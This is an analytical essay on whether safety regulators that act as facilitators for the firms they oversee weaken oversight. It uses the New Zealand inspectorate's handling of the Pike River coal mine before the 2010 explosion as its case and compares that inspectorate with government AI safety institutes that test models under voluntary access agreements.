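# When AI safety regulators act as facilitators for the firms they oversee

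## What a regulator does, and what changes when it acts as a facilitator

A safety regulator is a public body that makes firms keep dangerous activities within legal limits. Some regulators see their main job as helping firms comply, and judge their own work by how cooperative and satisfied those firms are. Does that outlook weaken oversight of hazardous technology? Does the answer also apply to the government institutes that test artificial intelligence (AI) models by agreement with the companies that make them?

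New Zealand had to face the first part of the question after an explosion in the Pike River coal mine killed 29 men in 2010. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, examined how government inspectors had dealt with the company. The second part is only a few years old. Britain founded its AI safety institute in 2023, and other governments followed.

### The tasks of a regulator and the ladder of measures

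In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave as Britain's minister for AI, Narayan (2026) discussed the early factory laws. Parliament had passed laws to protect children who worked in mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Britain created a factory inspectorate, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

A modern inspectorate sets rules, or advises the ministers who do, on matters such as how thick the wall of a tank must be or how much gas may gather in a tunnel before work stops. It gathers information from accident reports, from the plans that firms have to file and from workers who ring up. It inspects sites and compares what is there with what the papers show. It orders changes, and it punishes firms or takes them to a court that can. Some regulators also decide who may enter a trade, so that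 a firm needs a licence before it starts and must stop if it loses the licence. The Ministry for Regulation's *Regulatory Compliance Activities*, a short guide for New Zealand officials, calls this entry and exit control.

All of these tasks rest on the power to compel. Two New Zealand officials, Wauchop and Manch (2017), call regulation "ultimately the exercise of the coercive power of the state" in *Are Regulated Parties Customers?*. A firm cannot decline to take part unless it leaves the business.

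Textbooks usually draw the degrees of compulsion as a ladder. On the lowest rung, the inspector explains the rule and suggests a way to meet it. Next comes a spoken or written warning, followed by legal orders. An improvement notice requires a business to fix a named fault by a set date, and a prohibition notice requires it to stop an activity likely to cause serious harm. Above the notices are fines, then prosecution, and finally closure of the business or loss of its licence. The exact rungs vary from place to place. Lichfield District Council's *Determining what action is appropriate*, part of the English local authority's enforcement policy, gives an everyday example. For some offences, its officers usually start with a penalty that the offender can pay to avoid a conviction, and they usually prosecute repeat offences. Some of the orders they can serve require immediate action, while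 others allow a reasonable time.

A regulator needs options between advising a firm and shutting it down. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, warns in its guidance on inspections that regulators with only very severe sanctions will very rarely use them, because of the economic and social damage and the political backlash. Firms can work this out too. The OECD therefore advises giving inspectors a range of measures and making sure firms believe inspectors will use them.

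In 1992 the scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite turned the ladder into a strategy they called responsive regulation, in which a regulator begins with persuasion and moves to harsher measures when a firm does not cooperate. They drew it as a pyramid, wide at the bottom because persuasion should settle most cases. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, an article on how the public reacts to this strategy, describes such pyramids as sanction ladders with coercion as the last resort. *Regulatory Approaches, Models and Tools*, a guide from the Ministry for Regulation, adds that the regulator goes straight to a higher level when a breach is serious or somebody may get hurt, and comes back down once the firm complies. The guide also lists as weaknesses that some regulators lack the powers for every level and that the threat of prosecution may make people less willing to report incidents.

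Regulators differ in how many of the available enforcement measures they use. *Enforcement concepts and styles* (van der Heijden and Batura, 2022) reviews research on enforcement that relies on deterrence, enforcement that aims to bring firms into compliance, and mixtures of the two, such as responsive regulation.

### What makes a regulator facilitative

A facilitative regulator is one that sees its main task as helping firms comply or succeed, and rarely uses its coercive powers. Both conditions are necessary, so a regulator that helps firms a great deal but readily closes dangerous sites is not facilitative. Nor is one that watches firms closely and seldom punishes them because they seldom break the rules.

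A regulator has a client-service culture when it habitually treats the firms it regulates as customers and counts their satisfaction as a measure of success. The term describes how officials see firms and judge their own performance, whereas "facilitative" describes how they use their powers.

Officials have long disagreed about whether a regulated firm can be a customer. Wauchop and Manch recount the public-management scholar John Alford's argument that a regulated firm, unlike a shop's customer, cannot choose whether to deal with the regulator and does not consume what it produces. Alford also points out that the public is a third party to the relationship. Wauchop and Manch then describe a compromise that the US Food and Drug Administration put forward in 2004, under which a company is a customer while it receives guidance but not when it faces enforcement. *Regulated Experience (Rx)*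 (Warner and Pink, 2025), written by a strategist at New Zealand's maritime regulator and a consultant to regulators, objects to the word altogether because calling a firm a client creates expectations that conflict with the regulator's legal duties. A regulator's success depends on achieving what the statute requires rather than on satisfying its users, as a service's does.

Helping firms follow the rules is as much a part of a regulator's job as enforcing them, so friendliness alone is no reason for suspicion. Warner and Pink imagine a building inspector who patiently explains earthquake rules to a small business owner on Monday morning, issues formal notices that afternoon to a developer who keeps ignoring safety standards, and testifies in court on Friday against a builder who knowingly used bad materials.

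### One inspection, handled in different ways

An invented case illustrates the distinctions. An inspector visits a plant that keeps a flammable solvent in a large tank. The vapour leak alarm hasn't worked for two weeks. The manager has ordered a new one, which will take a month to arrive, and she plans to keep using the tank until then. The law allows the inspector to issue a prohibition notice.

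The inspector may begin with advice. He tells her that she can hire a portable detector, and she hires one that afternoon. Even the strictest regulators give this kind of advice. The inspector is still just as free to close the tank if the detector does not arrive.

Or the manager complains about the cost, and she and the inspector agree that the tank can stay in use if a detector is running by Friday. The inspector writes the date in his report and tells her that he will shut the tank if he finds none. On Friday he finds none, and he shuts it. This is cooperation backed by a credible threat. If she had hired a detector, an onlooker would have seen only a pleasant visit and a kept promise, although the threat may have been part of the reason she kept it.

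A facilitative inspector, who may know a great deal about solvents, could make the same bargain. If the plant has no detector on Friday, he calls two hire firms on the manager's behalf and gives her another week, and then another. He could still close the tank, but he does not because he and his superiors think their job is to bring the plant into compliance with its goodwill, and a prohibition notice would feel like a failure to them.

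If the agency has a client-service culture, the manager receives a questionnaire after the visit asking whether the inspector was helpful and understood her business. Her ratings go into the agency's annual report and perhaps into the inspector's appraisal, while nobody may be counting the dead alarms that inspectors found and got repaired. Such a culture often goes with facilitation, but each can exist without the other. An agency that is proud of its satisfaction scores may still close tanks. Another may avoid issuing notices because it believes punishment teaches firms to hide their faults, yet never ask managers whether they were satisfied.

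If the manager bribes the inspector to write that the alarm works, the tank also stays in use. But both of them know this is a crime and hide it, whereas the facilitative inspector records that the alarm is dead and would defend his patience to anyone who asked. *Regulatory Capture*, an article on how regulators come to side with an industry, classes bribes, threats to deny reappointment and promises of a later job as corruption rather than capture. In regulatory capture, an industry uses its influence to repeatedly turn regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Capture may have made an agency facilitative, but a minister's instructions could have done so too.

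Suppose the inspector is strict but has too few colleagues. He sets a Friday deadline and intends to close the tank if the firm misses it, but he has three hundred other sites and does not get back until spring. More staff would fix this problem, whereas in a facilitative agency they would only make more visits of the same kind.

Finally, without the law, an inspector who finds the dead alarm can tell the manager that the tank should close but can do nothing further, because no statute lets him order anything and he is on the site only at her invitation. If he presses her too hard, she may not invite him again.

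In four of these versions, the plant keeps using the tank without an alarm, and the files contain no order against it. An outsider therefore cannot tell from a low count of notices whether the regulator is facilitative, corrupt, short of staff or short of powers. To tell which, the outsider has to find out what the inspectors could have done and why they did not do it.

### AI safety institutes and their roles

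An AI safety institute is in roughly the same position as the inspector who comes by invitation. It is a government body that tests advanced AI models, the trained systems behind chatbots and AI agents, for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computers and helping people make biological or chemical weapons. It usually has no power to compel access or block a release. Much of its work is pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model before its developer releases it. This work depends on voluntary access, which the developer often grants under a written agreement and can withdraw.

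Three bodies come up most often. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), originally the AI Safety Institute, is a government research organisation with more than a hundred technical staff. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is its small counterpart within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, which provides for fines.

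The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By early November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

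Most AI safety institutes are not regulators in law. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that Britain's AISI "is not a regulator". It adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release or hear of incidents, or that anybody will act when its assessment differs from the company's. British law may change. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion article critical of the plan, the government proposed a clause in October 2026 that would let it inspect AI companies and require them to test their models. The EU already takes a different approach. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six ways of governing AI, classifies AISI as pre-deployment evaluation and the EU's AI Act as comprehensive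 regulation.

A facilitative regulator has coercive powers but rarely uses them, so an institute without such powers cannot be one in the strict sense. Its staff can still come to think of developers as customers, and it may have several roles towards them at once. The solvent plant example shows how four roles differ. A regulator can order the manager to stop using the tank. An evaluator tests the alarm and reports the result, and somebody else decides how to respond. A research partner works with the plant's engineers on a better alarm. A promoter wants the plant to sell more solvent and may speak up for it with foreign governments.

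One body can combine these roles in various ways. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes how the American car-safety agency runs cars into walls with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and prescribes national standards, which makes it both an evaluator and a regulator. AISI is an evaluator and a research partner. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI's scientists were testing the latest generation of models in October 2026, following work with the developers and the US government. AISI also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, which develops such models.

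The American centre has a third role, which is to promote the industry. In 2025 it worked with two leading developers to find security faults in their systems, and the companies then made improvements, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). That work combined research partnership and evaluation. But the duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which is a promoter's job. A body that must both promote an industry and police its safety has a dual mandate. CAISSI nearly fits the term, but it has no power to police the industry it promotes and tests.

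## How inspectors dealt with the Pike River mine

Pike River was a small, new coal mine under the Paparoa Range on the west coast of New Zealand's South Island. Miners reached the coal through a single 2.3-kilometre tunnel that sloped upwards through stone and across a geological fault. The owner, Pike River Coal Ltd, had no other mine. It had forecast more than a million tonnes of coal a year by 2008. By November 2010 it had shipped a total of 42,000 tonnes and depended on loans and new money from shareholders, according to the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy (2012). A High Court judge led the inquiry, and one of its two other members was Queensland's commissioner for mine safety.

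The company was counting on hydro mining, in which a high-pressure jet of water cuts the coal. The method suits thick, broken seams, but it releases a lot of methane, a gas that occurs naturally in coal and is explosive when it makes up between 5 and 15 per cent of the air. Mines keep methane below that range mainly by ventilation, using fans to move fresh air in, past the places where people work, and out again. Hydro mining at Pike River began on 19 September 2010 and left a growing, unventilated void in which methane could gather.

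At 3:45 on the afternoon of Friday 19 November the mine exploded with 31 men inside. Two men in the tunnel, away from the workings, got out. The other 29 died at once or soon afterwards, from the blast or from poisonous gas and lack of oxygen. Three more explosions followed within nine days. Methane fuelled the first, and the experts who studied the explosion thought the void was the most likely source, because a roof fall there could have driven the gas into the roadways. Nobody could establish what ignited the gas. Police reopened their criminal investigation in 2018. On the sixteenth anniversary of the disaster the families were still waiting for a decision on charges, according to 1News' *'It's a disgrace': Pike River families on 16-year wait for justice* (2026).

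### The inspectors and their powers

The Department of Labour was responsible for inspecting mines. Michael Firmin, who had a degree in mineral technology and a mine manager's certificate, dealt with Pike River until 2008. Kevin Poynter, who had worked in coal for about thirty years and managed three mines, then took over, at first as a trainee. The commission considered both men adequately qualified.

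Inspectors could enter any workplace, demand records and seize evidence. They could issue improvement and prohibition notices, penalise lesser offences with infringement notices, and prosecute. The most serious offences carried up to two years in prison and a fine of NZ$500,000.

The department's policy was to match the response to the employer. With a cooperative employer, the inspector would normally seek a negotiated agreement, in which the two settled on an improvement without a legal order. The inspector had to put the agreement in writing with a completion date, and would ordinarily issue a notice if the employer broke it. Firmin and Poynter regarded the company as responsible and never used anything stronger than negotiated agreements with it, and they left out the completion dates. Firmin told the commission that his letters should have included dates, but that a deadline "presents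 its own problems", since the work might be finished a week late.

### The main fan

Firmin made the department's first inspection on 13 February 2007, when the tunnel was only 320 metres long. Peter Whittall, a senior manager who later became chief executive, told him that the mine's main ventilation fan would be underground, with a back-up fan on the surface. Whittall said he had looked at the regulations and found nothing to prohibit this. The company had not yet assessed the risks. Its managers met to do so two days later but never finished the report.

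Coal mines put their main fans on the surface because an underground fan is close to methane and coal dust, which a faulty motor can ignite. An explosion is also more likely to wreck an underground fan, just when any survivors need air. The commission could find no other coal mine, in any country, that kept its main fan underground.

Firmin was uneasy. He had seen such fans in hard-rock tunnels but never in a coal mine. He checked the New Zealand regulations, which did not forbid the arrangement, and said he searchedonline for foreign rules and found no ban there either. He concluded that other mines kept their fans outside because they were easier to maintain there. His letter to the company two weeks after the visit dealt with roof support and did not mention the fan. He did not discuss his doubts with anyone or consider asking an expert.

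The same regulations required employers to take all practicable steps to supply fresh air wherever employees could go. Firmin could have asked the company to show that an underground fan met this duty, and he had the power to demand its risk assessment. He had another chance that November, when he learned that the fan would now go on the far side of the fault, where the rock changed to coal. He asked for details, which the company did not yet have. Poynter took over the following year and never inspected the fan after its installation in 2010.

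The commission judged the department's actions inadequate. It did not accept that the foreign rules were obscure, since those of the United States, Canada, Queensland and New South Wales either require main fans to be on the surface or assume they will be. Firmin would probably have learned this by calling an Australian inspector. In the commission's view, his silence in 2007 made it harder for Poynter to object later and influenced what followed. The explosion disabled the underground fan and damaged the one on the surface, which did not start as planned, so the mine had no working ventilation.

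### The methane ignitions of November 2008

By late 2008 the tunnel had nearly reached the fault, and gas had begun to appear. On 11 November a roadheader, a machine that cuts tunnels, released methane, and its cutting head struck hard rock and ignited the gas. This happened several times. Two days later the company's production manager, Kobus Louw, telephoned Poynter. By the next day the two had agreed that the crews would stop using the roadheader, advance by drilling and blasting instead, and leave the mine whenever they fired a charge. Poynter also told Louw in writing that the company should now treat Pike River as a gassy mine.

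Within days Harry Bell rang him. Bell was a former chief inspector of coal mines who had supervised the early tunnelling for the contractor, McConnell Dowell, and a senior employee of that firm had told him of ten ignitions in a fortnight. Bell blamed poor ventilation, because the only air came from a fan near the entrance that pushed it up the tunnel. He said that the department should prohibit work until the company improved the ventilation, and that he did not mind if the company learned who had reported it.

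Poynter decided he could not intervene, because no law prescribed how to ventilate a coal mine and blowing air in was an accepted method. Yet on 19 November he wrote to Louw that insufficient ventilation at the face had probably caused the ignitions, and that the matter was of extreme concern. The next day he and Firmin discussed stopping work until a ventilation engineer had made an assessment, but they chose to wait for a new risk assessment from the company.

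Poynter received information in pieces, often after pressing for it. On Christmas Eve he wrote that the company had told him of two ignitions, while several people had told him of at least ten. Louw replied that he knew of a few, on four shifts, and that if there had been more, the supervisors had chosen not to report them. Poynter closed the file in February 2009.

Poynter was still a trainee without an inspector's warrant, which helps to explain why he consulted so much, but Firmin was a full inspector. The commission credited Poynter with a quick first response and persistence, but thought he had misread the law. The regulation required a supply of fresh air to every workplace and left the method to the company. Poynter therefore had to judge whether enough air was reaching the face, and his email shows that he doubted it. The commission also thought the company's late and grudging answers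 should have made the department reconsider how compliant the company was. The department hired two outside reviewers, Gunningham and Neal, who thought the inspectors' approach was sound.

### The crushed foot and the tied-down lever

Early on 14 February 2010 a miner was using a roadheader to fix bolts into the roof of a new roadway. The roof was too high for the automatic bolting rig, so he climbed onto it to help by hand. The rig retracted and crushed his foot. A helicopter took him to hospital.

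Poynter was at the mine within five hours and wrote a detailed report. The miner had broken the mine's rules. A deputy, the official in charge of safety on the shift, had seen somebody do much the same thing earlier that night and had not stopped it from happening again. Nobody had taken the faulty rig out of service, and an apprentice fitter was operating the machine without authorisation. Poynter concluded that the company, the deputy and the injured man might all have broken the law. He recommended no further action, reasoning that the company had dismissed the deputy and corrected the faults, and that the miner had suffered enough. His manager agreed.

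When Poynter closed the file in September, he added that someone had tied down the "deadman" lever on the machine's other bolter with a cable tie. The lever is meant to stop the machine when the operator lets go. He correctly recorded that this had played no part in the accident, but he did not investigate who had tied it down or how often workers did such things. He later said he had spoken to the mine manager, Douglas White, several times about warning the workforce not to override safety devices. Workers elsewhere in the mine were bypassing the methane sensors that cut the power to their machines when the gas rose too high. Poynter told the hearing that he had not known this and would have investigated if he had.

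The commission found it "difficult to fathom" why there was no prosecution, or at least a written warning. Prosecuting an employer that had already acted is debatable. The case for a warning is stronger, since it would have taken Poynter little effort and would have let the department issue an infringement notice without another warning the next time he found a similar breach. Gunningham and Neal, by contrast, judged his handling entirely consistent with responsive regulation.

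### The second exit

If a fire or rockfall blocks a mine's only exit, everyone behind it is trapped. New Zealand's regulations therefore required employers to take all practicable steps to provide "suitable and sufficient" outlets, and to consider the need for at least two separate ones. Pike River's exits were its tunnel and its ventilation shaft, which required a climb of more than 100 metres by ladder. The company meant to use the shaft as an exit only until it could build one that people could walk out through. In May 2008 Louw told the inspectors that the ladder would serve for about seven months.

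Part of the shaft then collapsed, and work on the mine fell far behind. The ladders were in place by mid-2009. That October two employees tested the climb and gave up less than halfway. In March 2010 a group that included White and the company's safety manager, Neville Rockhouse, concluded that the shaft was unsuitable as an escape route if the air was unbreathable.

Poynter raised the subject on 8 April 2010. He looked at the shaft and decided that it was technically an exit, because a person could climb the ladder, but not a suitable way to escape in an emergency. He asked the company for a plan and a timeline for a proper emergency exit. He also considered issuing a notice, but thought it might fail if the company challenged it in court, because the shaft technically counted as an exit.

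Four days later Rockhouse sent Poynter the record of the March meeting. The group had agreed not to count the shaft as a second exit unless the company carried out another full risk assessment. Poynter now had written evidence that the company's own managers had rejected the argument he expected to face in court. The record did not mention building an exit that miners could use on foot.

In August the inspector raised the matter again and wrote in the department's database that the shaft met the minimum requirement. On 31 August he wrote to White that, with coal extraction about to start and more men underground, the mine needed another exit "as soon as possible", and again asked for a plan and timeline. He set no deadline for a reply, and hydro mining began less than three weeks later.

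At his next inspection, on 2 November, 17 days before the mine exploded, Poynter received the plan. The company proposed an exit 250 metres beyond the existing workings, which would also serve as a second intake for fresh air. It estimated that driving the 1,400 metres of roadway needed to get there would take more than 50 weeks, yet it hoped to finish between June and September 2011. Poynter saw that the company meant to start full hydro production before it had built the exit. He thought this unsatisfactory and decided to raise it with management.

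At the hearing the inspector said that the regulation was hard to interpret, that someone more senior had to decide on a prohibition notice, and that he had believed management was treating the exit as a priority. The commission did not accept this. It held that a prohibition notice was the only appropriate response once the company turned to hydro mining.

The inspector's legal worry deserves some sympathy, since no court had ruled on the point and losing such a case makes an inspector's next threat less credible. But the regulation required a suitable exit, and he had already decided that this one was unsuitable for an emergency.

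### The records that nobody read

During an inspection in January 2010, Poynter noticed the mine's accident register on a computer screen and asked for the last three months of entries. The company emailed him 41 pages the same day, but he never reviewed them. He said he had no time, and the department had given its inspectors no system for analysing such documents and no training in audits. His inspections, which he arranged with the mine, consisted of going underground and looking.

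A visitor could not learn the state of the air at Pike River that way, because methane levels change from hour to hour, but the records gave a much better picture. In the last 48 days before the explosion, deputies with hand-held detectors made 48 reports of methane at 2 per cent or more, the level at which the law required the company to withdraw its workers. In 21 of those reports the reading was 5 per cent, the lower limit of the explosive range, and the true level may have been higher because the detectors could not show more than that. Masaoki Nishioka, a Japanese expert helping to start up the hydro equipment, noted methane above 5 per cent nine times in his daily log between 20 September and 15 October.

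The company should have notified the department of the explosive readings but did not, so Poynter first saw these figures at the hearing. Counsel took him through schedules that the commission's staff had compiled and charts from a sensor at the top of the ventilation shaft. He agreed that peaks on the charts meant higher gas levels somewhere below, since the gas thins as it rises. He said each peak should have led to a notification, and together they suggested that the mine could not control its gas. He had known of only one incident, in which a deputy rang him to ask when the rules required people to leave.

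He was visibly dismayed, and the commissioners called what had happened a failure of the department and not of individuals. Even so, the inspectors could have demanded the records at any time, and Poynter got the 41 pages within hours of asking.

### The prohibition notice that the department never issued

At the end of its chapter on the inspectors, the commission concluded that a well-led and competent regulator would probably have issued a prohibition notice when hydro mining began in September 2010 without a usable second exit. The notice would have stopped hydro mining until the company had built the second air intake and exit, and would have given it the chance to improve ventilation and methane control.

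The exit itself would probably have saved nobody, because the men died too soon to walk out and, as far as anyone knows, the explosion did not block the tunnel. But the halt might have mattered. If the company's estimate of 50 weeks was right, there would have been no hydro mining on 19 November 2010 or for most of a year afterwards, and the void in the hydro panel would not have existed. By November the void measured about 6,000 cubic metres. The experts thought it could have held up to 5,000 cubic metres of methane, and they estimated that the explosion consumed perhaps 2,000.

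That is a strong argument, but it depends on the void being the source of the methane. The experts also considered that methane might have collected in the western workings, where crews were driving new roadways and had reported high readings that morning. A notice against hydro mining would have left those crews at work, with the same underground fan and electrical equipment. In its overview, the commission went further and said the department should have stopped the company from operating the mine at all until its safety systems were adequate. Such an order would have covered both possible sources, but it would have needed much more evidence than Poynter had read.

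Nobody can know how the company would have responded, either. It had promised its workers a bonus, starting at NZ$13,000, for getting hydro production going, and in June it had forecast a cash shortage. It might have gone to court, collapsed, or rushed to build the new roadways and created other dangers.

Hindsight is therefore a serious problem for the claim that a notice would have saved the men, but a smaller problem for the claim that the department should have issued it. By the end of August, Poynter had decided that the ladder was not a workable means of escape, had a document in which the company's managers agreed, and knew that coal extraction was about to begin. None of this depends on the methane records, the cause of the explosion or even whether an explosion happened. The commission also said that the lack of an exit called for a notice, even though it found that this probably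 made no difference to the deaths, so it was not simply reasoning backwards from them.

The files of a mine that exploded cannot show how often a notice of this kind would stop a mine that would have run safely for years. The law requires two exits, even though this causes some needless stoppages, because nobody can tell beforehand which mine will need the second one. At Pike River, a fire or a large rockfall in the tunnel would have left the men behind it with only the ladder as a way out.

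## Why the New Zealand inspectorate was weak

By the end of August 2010, the inspector Kevin Poynter had decided that the ladder at the Pike River mine was not a suitable emergency exit. The law allowed an inspector to stop the mine from operating, but he wrote another letter instead. He and Michael Firmin may have had too much sympathy for the company, or two men may have been too few to do the work of a whole inspectorate. They may also have been following their department's priorities, and those priorities may have been wrong.

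If the inspectorate was weak because inspectors sympathised with the company, they should have treated Pike River more gently than other mines. If there were too few inspectors, they should have missed many faults but acted firmly on those they found. If the department's goals were to blame, inspectors should have been just as lenient at other mines, with their managers' approval. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they call for different remedies. For example, hiring more inspectors would not have helped much if the department had taught them all to avoid issuing notices.

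### The Robens report and the 1992 Act

Until 1992 New Zealand had a separate safety law for coal mines, the Coal Mines Act 1979. *Major change is required*, the reform part of the Pike River Royal Commission's report, describes a specialist inspectorate that enforced the Act's detailed rules. A mine could not start its year's work until an inspector had approved the plans. Inspectors visited large mines weekly and small ones monthly, sometimes without notice, and the chief inspector had usually managed a big, difficult mine. The commission warned against nostalgia for this period, since a fire at a mine near Reefton killed four people in 1985.

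The ideas that replaced this system came from Britain. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens reviewed British workplace safety law and recommended replacing rules about particular hazards with broad duties, leaving each employer to work out how to meet them. The committee wanted more self-regulation and less reliance on the state.

The committee attached conditions that made its proposal stricter than a light-touch approach. Employers would need regulations and codes of practice that explained what the broad duties meant in their own industry. Workers had to help design and monitor safety policies. The state needed a regulator devoted solely to safety, run by an executive board and kept outside any government department. Robens warned that inside a department, responsibility would pass up to senior officials and ministers who gave safety "whatever time they are able to spare". Britain eventually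 set up such a body, the Health and Safety Executive.

New Zealand adopted most of the Robens committee's legal proposals in the Health and Safety in Employment Act 1992, which required employers to "take all practicable steps" to keep workers safe. It repealed the coal mining law but made the Department of Labour responsible for the new Act. The department also dealt with immigration, employment relations and accident compensation, and by 2010 it administered 23 Acts. New Zealand had regulators close to the Robens model for aviation and shipping, but not for workplaces in general.

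Underground coal mining never got an approved code of practice either, and the commission thought the regulations it had from 1999 were incomplete. Inspectors sometimes looked up the repealed rules, or foreign ones, to decide whether a mine was complying. Poynter and Firmin had ample legal power but little written guidance on what counted as a "practicable" step in a coal mine, which helps to explain why they feared losing in court. The commission nevertheless put most of the blame on how officials had administered the Act rather than on the Act itself.

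### From more than twenty people to two

Between 1993 and 1998 the mining inspectorate was a group of 20 to 25 people in the Ministry of Commerce, including coal inspectors, mining engineers and quarry inspectors. Levies on the industry paid for almost all of it. In 1998 the government moved the group to the Department of Labour. Several inspectors resigned, and only two made the move. RNZ's *Mine changes led to Pike tragedy, inquiry told* (2011) reports that Robin Hughes, a former chief inspector of coal mines, traced the Pike River disaster to this decision in his evidence. He said the government had ignored strong objections from the inspectors.

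For most of the next twelve years the department had one or two mines inspectors for the whole country. Firmin was the only one from December 2006 to April 2008, and both visits on which he heard about Pike River's underground fan fell in that period. He could have telephoned Australia, but New Zealand had no other mines inspector who could check his reasoning.

When Poynter joined him, the two men shared responsibility for about a thousand mines, quarries and tunnels. They divided the South Island at a river and took turns covering the North Island, six months at a time. In the year to June 1997, the old inspectorate had made 157 inspections of 18 underground coal mines, an average of 8.7 per mine. By the late 2000s, the department planned four per mine each year. An inspection of a large mine took four to eight hours.

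The inspectors also had little training. Poynter said his ventilation course was about places such as factories and warehouses. Firmin asked for training in ventilation and geology, but his managers told him that he only needed to check whether a company had systems. None of the managers above him had worked in mining. Because money was short, one of them temporarily refused him permission to travel, which would have ruled out nearly all the mine inspections he had planned for the year.

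The department as a whole had limited funds. In 2008–09 it spent about 19 Australian dollars per employee on workplace safety, against an average of 30 in the Australian states. More inspection of mines was also hard to justify, because mines already had more inspectors and inspections per site than any other kind of workplace. That comparison, however, leaves out catastrophic hazards, which rarely cause accidents but cause very great harm when they do.

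The inspectors' warnings reached the managers above them. In July 2009 Poynter told the Mining Steering Group, a committee of inspectors and managers, that before an accident at the Beaconsfield mine, Tasmania's chief inspector had written to his minister that he could not provide an adequate service. On 12 February 2010 the group wrote in a memorandum to the managers in charge of workplace inspection that the potential for a catastrophe was "very real" and that the department had no realistic way to cover all the high-hazard sites. Minutes dated five days later record that the managers had refused a third inspector.

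A third inspector might not have made much difference to Pike River. Poynter received his warrant 14 months after joining the department, so anyone recruited after February 2010 would probably still have been a trainee when the mine exploded. The refusal to hire one matters more as evidence that the managers decided to carry on with two inspectors after reading that two were not enough and that a disaster was possible.

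The shortage of people and training accounts for much of what went wrong. It explains why Poynter never read the accident register, and it partly explains why Firmin did not find the foreign rules on fans. It is a much less convincing explanation for how the inspectorate handled the second exit, because Poynter had looked at the shaft, read the managers' own doubts about it and spent time writing to the company several times.

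### Agreements in place of notices

Between 2004/05 and 2009/10 the department recorded 2,969 negotiated agreements with coal mines and 57 infringement notices. From the start of 2005 to mid-2011 it issued 123 improvement notices and 11 prohibition notices. Seven of the 11 prohibition notices date from 2010 or later.

The department counted only 191 assessments of coal mines over roughly the same years as the three thousand agreements, which would mean about fifteen agreements per assessment. Either most of the agreements concerned small matters or the two counts cover different things, so the total doesn't show that inspectors chose three thousand times to bargain when they might have closed a mine.

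The department introduced negotiated agreements in 2005. It issued 73 improvement notices to coal mines that year, five the next year, and no more than 16 in any later year. It had only one mines inspector until July 2005 and never more than two that year, so even a very small inspectorate could issue dozens of formal orders when orders were its normal tool.

In the first half of 2011, after the explosion, the department issued five prohibition notices to coal mines, one more than in the five years from 2005 to 2009. The Act had not changed, and a third inspector had still not arrived. The figures are small, and the Australian experts the government had brought in to audit the underground coal mines may have found faults that Firmin and Poynter would have missed. Even so, the increase is hard to explain if only a lack of staff had held the inspectors back. More likely, stopping a mine no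 longer seemed extreme after 29 deaths.

The inspectors treated at least one other mine as gently as Pike River. A gold mine, which the Pike River Royal Commission did not name, had operated for many years with a single long entrance and no other way out, in breach of the regulations. Earlier inspectors had visited without raising the breach. Poynter raised it in March 2010, but the department did not issue an improvement notice until August, and the owner disputed it. By September Firmin was working on a negotiated agreement to build a second exit, and the owner accepted one in October.

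The inspectors were as patient with the gold mine's owner as with Pike River Coal, and the inspector who accepted a delay to Pike River's exit was the first to object to the gold mine's exit. This is evidence against special sympathy for one company, but the inspectors may still have sympathised with mine owners in general. Both had spent much of their working lives in the industry, and they dealt mainly with managers. The department did not give miners the inspectors' contact details, and Firmin could not remember a worker from an underground coal mine ever ringing him about safety.

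### What the department rewarded

The department's stated aim was voluntary compliance with as little intervention as possible. Poynter told the hearing that nobody with a technical background had ever reviewed his approach with him, but that he "was praised from time to time" for following what his superiors called the modern view of a regulator. He had an interest in saying that he had done as he was told, but the Pike River Royal Commission also concluded that the inspectors had followed departmental policy, except that they failed to set dates for agreements and sometimes did not write them down.

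Poynter told his team leader what he knew in detailed monthly reports. His report of 7 May 2010 recorded that miners at Pike River had asked about the second exit and that using it meant climbing 120 metres. A later report mentioned that the company had agreed to build another exit as soon as possible. His managers, who had never worked in a mine, saw no reason to change their approach.

In the year to June 2011, 29 men died at Pike River. The department's annual report for that year measured its performance by the percentage of customers satisfied with its service, how quickly officials finished investigations and answered online enquiries, and similar measures. Based on these, the department recorded that it had "delivered" healthier and safer workplaces.

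The department counted satisfied customers as a success, which shows at least the beginnings of a client-service culture. But it also measured safety, by counting how many workplaces had fixed their faults within six months. In its chapters on the department, the commission did not trace any decision about Pike River to the satisfaction scores. The scores are better evidence of what senior officials considered worth knowing than of why Poynter wrote a letter in August 2010.

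The department's published plans for 2010–13 and 2011–14, called statements of intent, focused on improving economic performance more than on safety. The job description of its senior adviser on mining mentioned productivity in the coal industry as well as safety. In March 2010, a month after the managers had refused the third inspector, an official added the lack of mining staff to the department's risk register and noted "reputational risk in an event", but the commission remarked that the real issue was the safety of the miners.

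The Department of Labour's failing looks more like inattention than a deliberate choice to put coal production ahead of lives. Promoting investment in minerals was the Ministry of Economic Development's job. On the day of the explosion, the only person in the department's two senior leadership teams with expertise in health and safety was an acting deputy chief executive with relevant legal experience. The request for a third inspector had started seven levels down and spent months moving up the hierarchy before someone declined it. After fatal accidents at two other coal mines in 2006, the minister had asked whether to bring back detailed rules and a separate inspectorate. The review took three years, shifted its focus towards the problems of very small mines and left the inspectorate unchanged. Robens had predicted something close to this for a safety regulator inside a large department.

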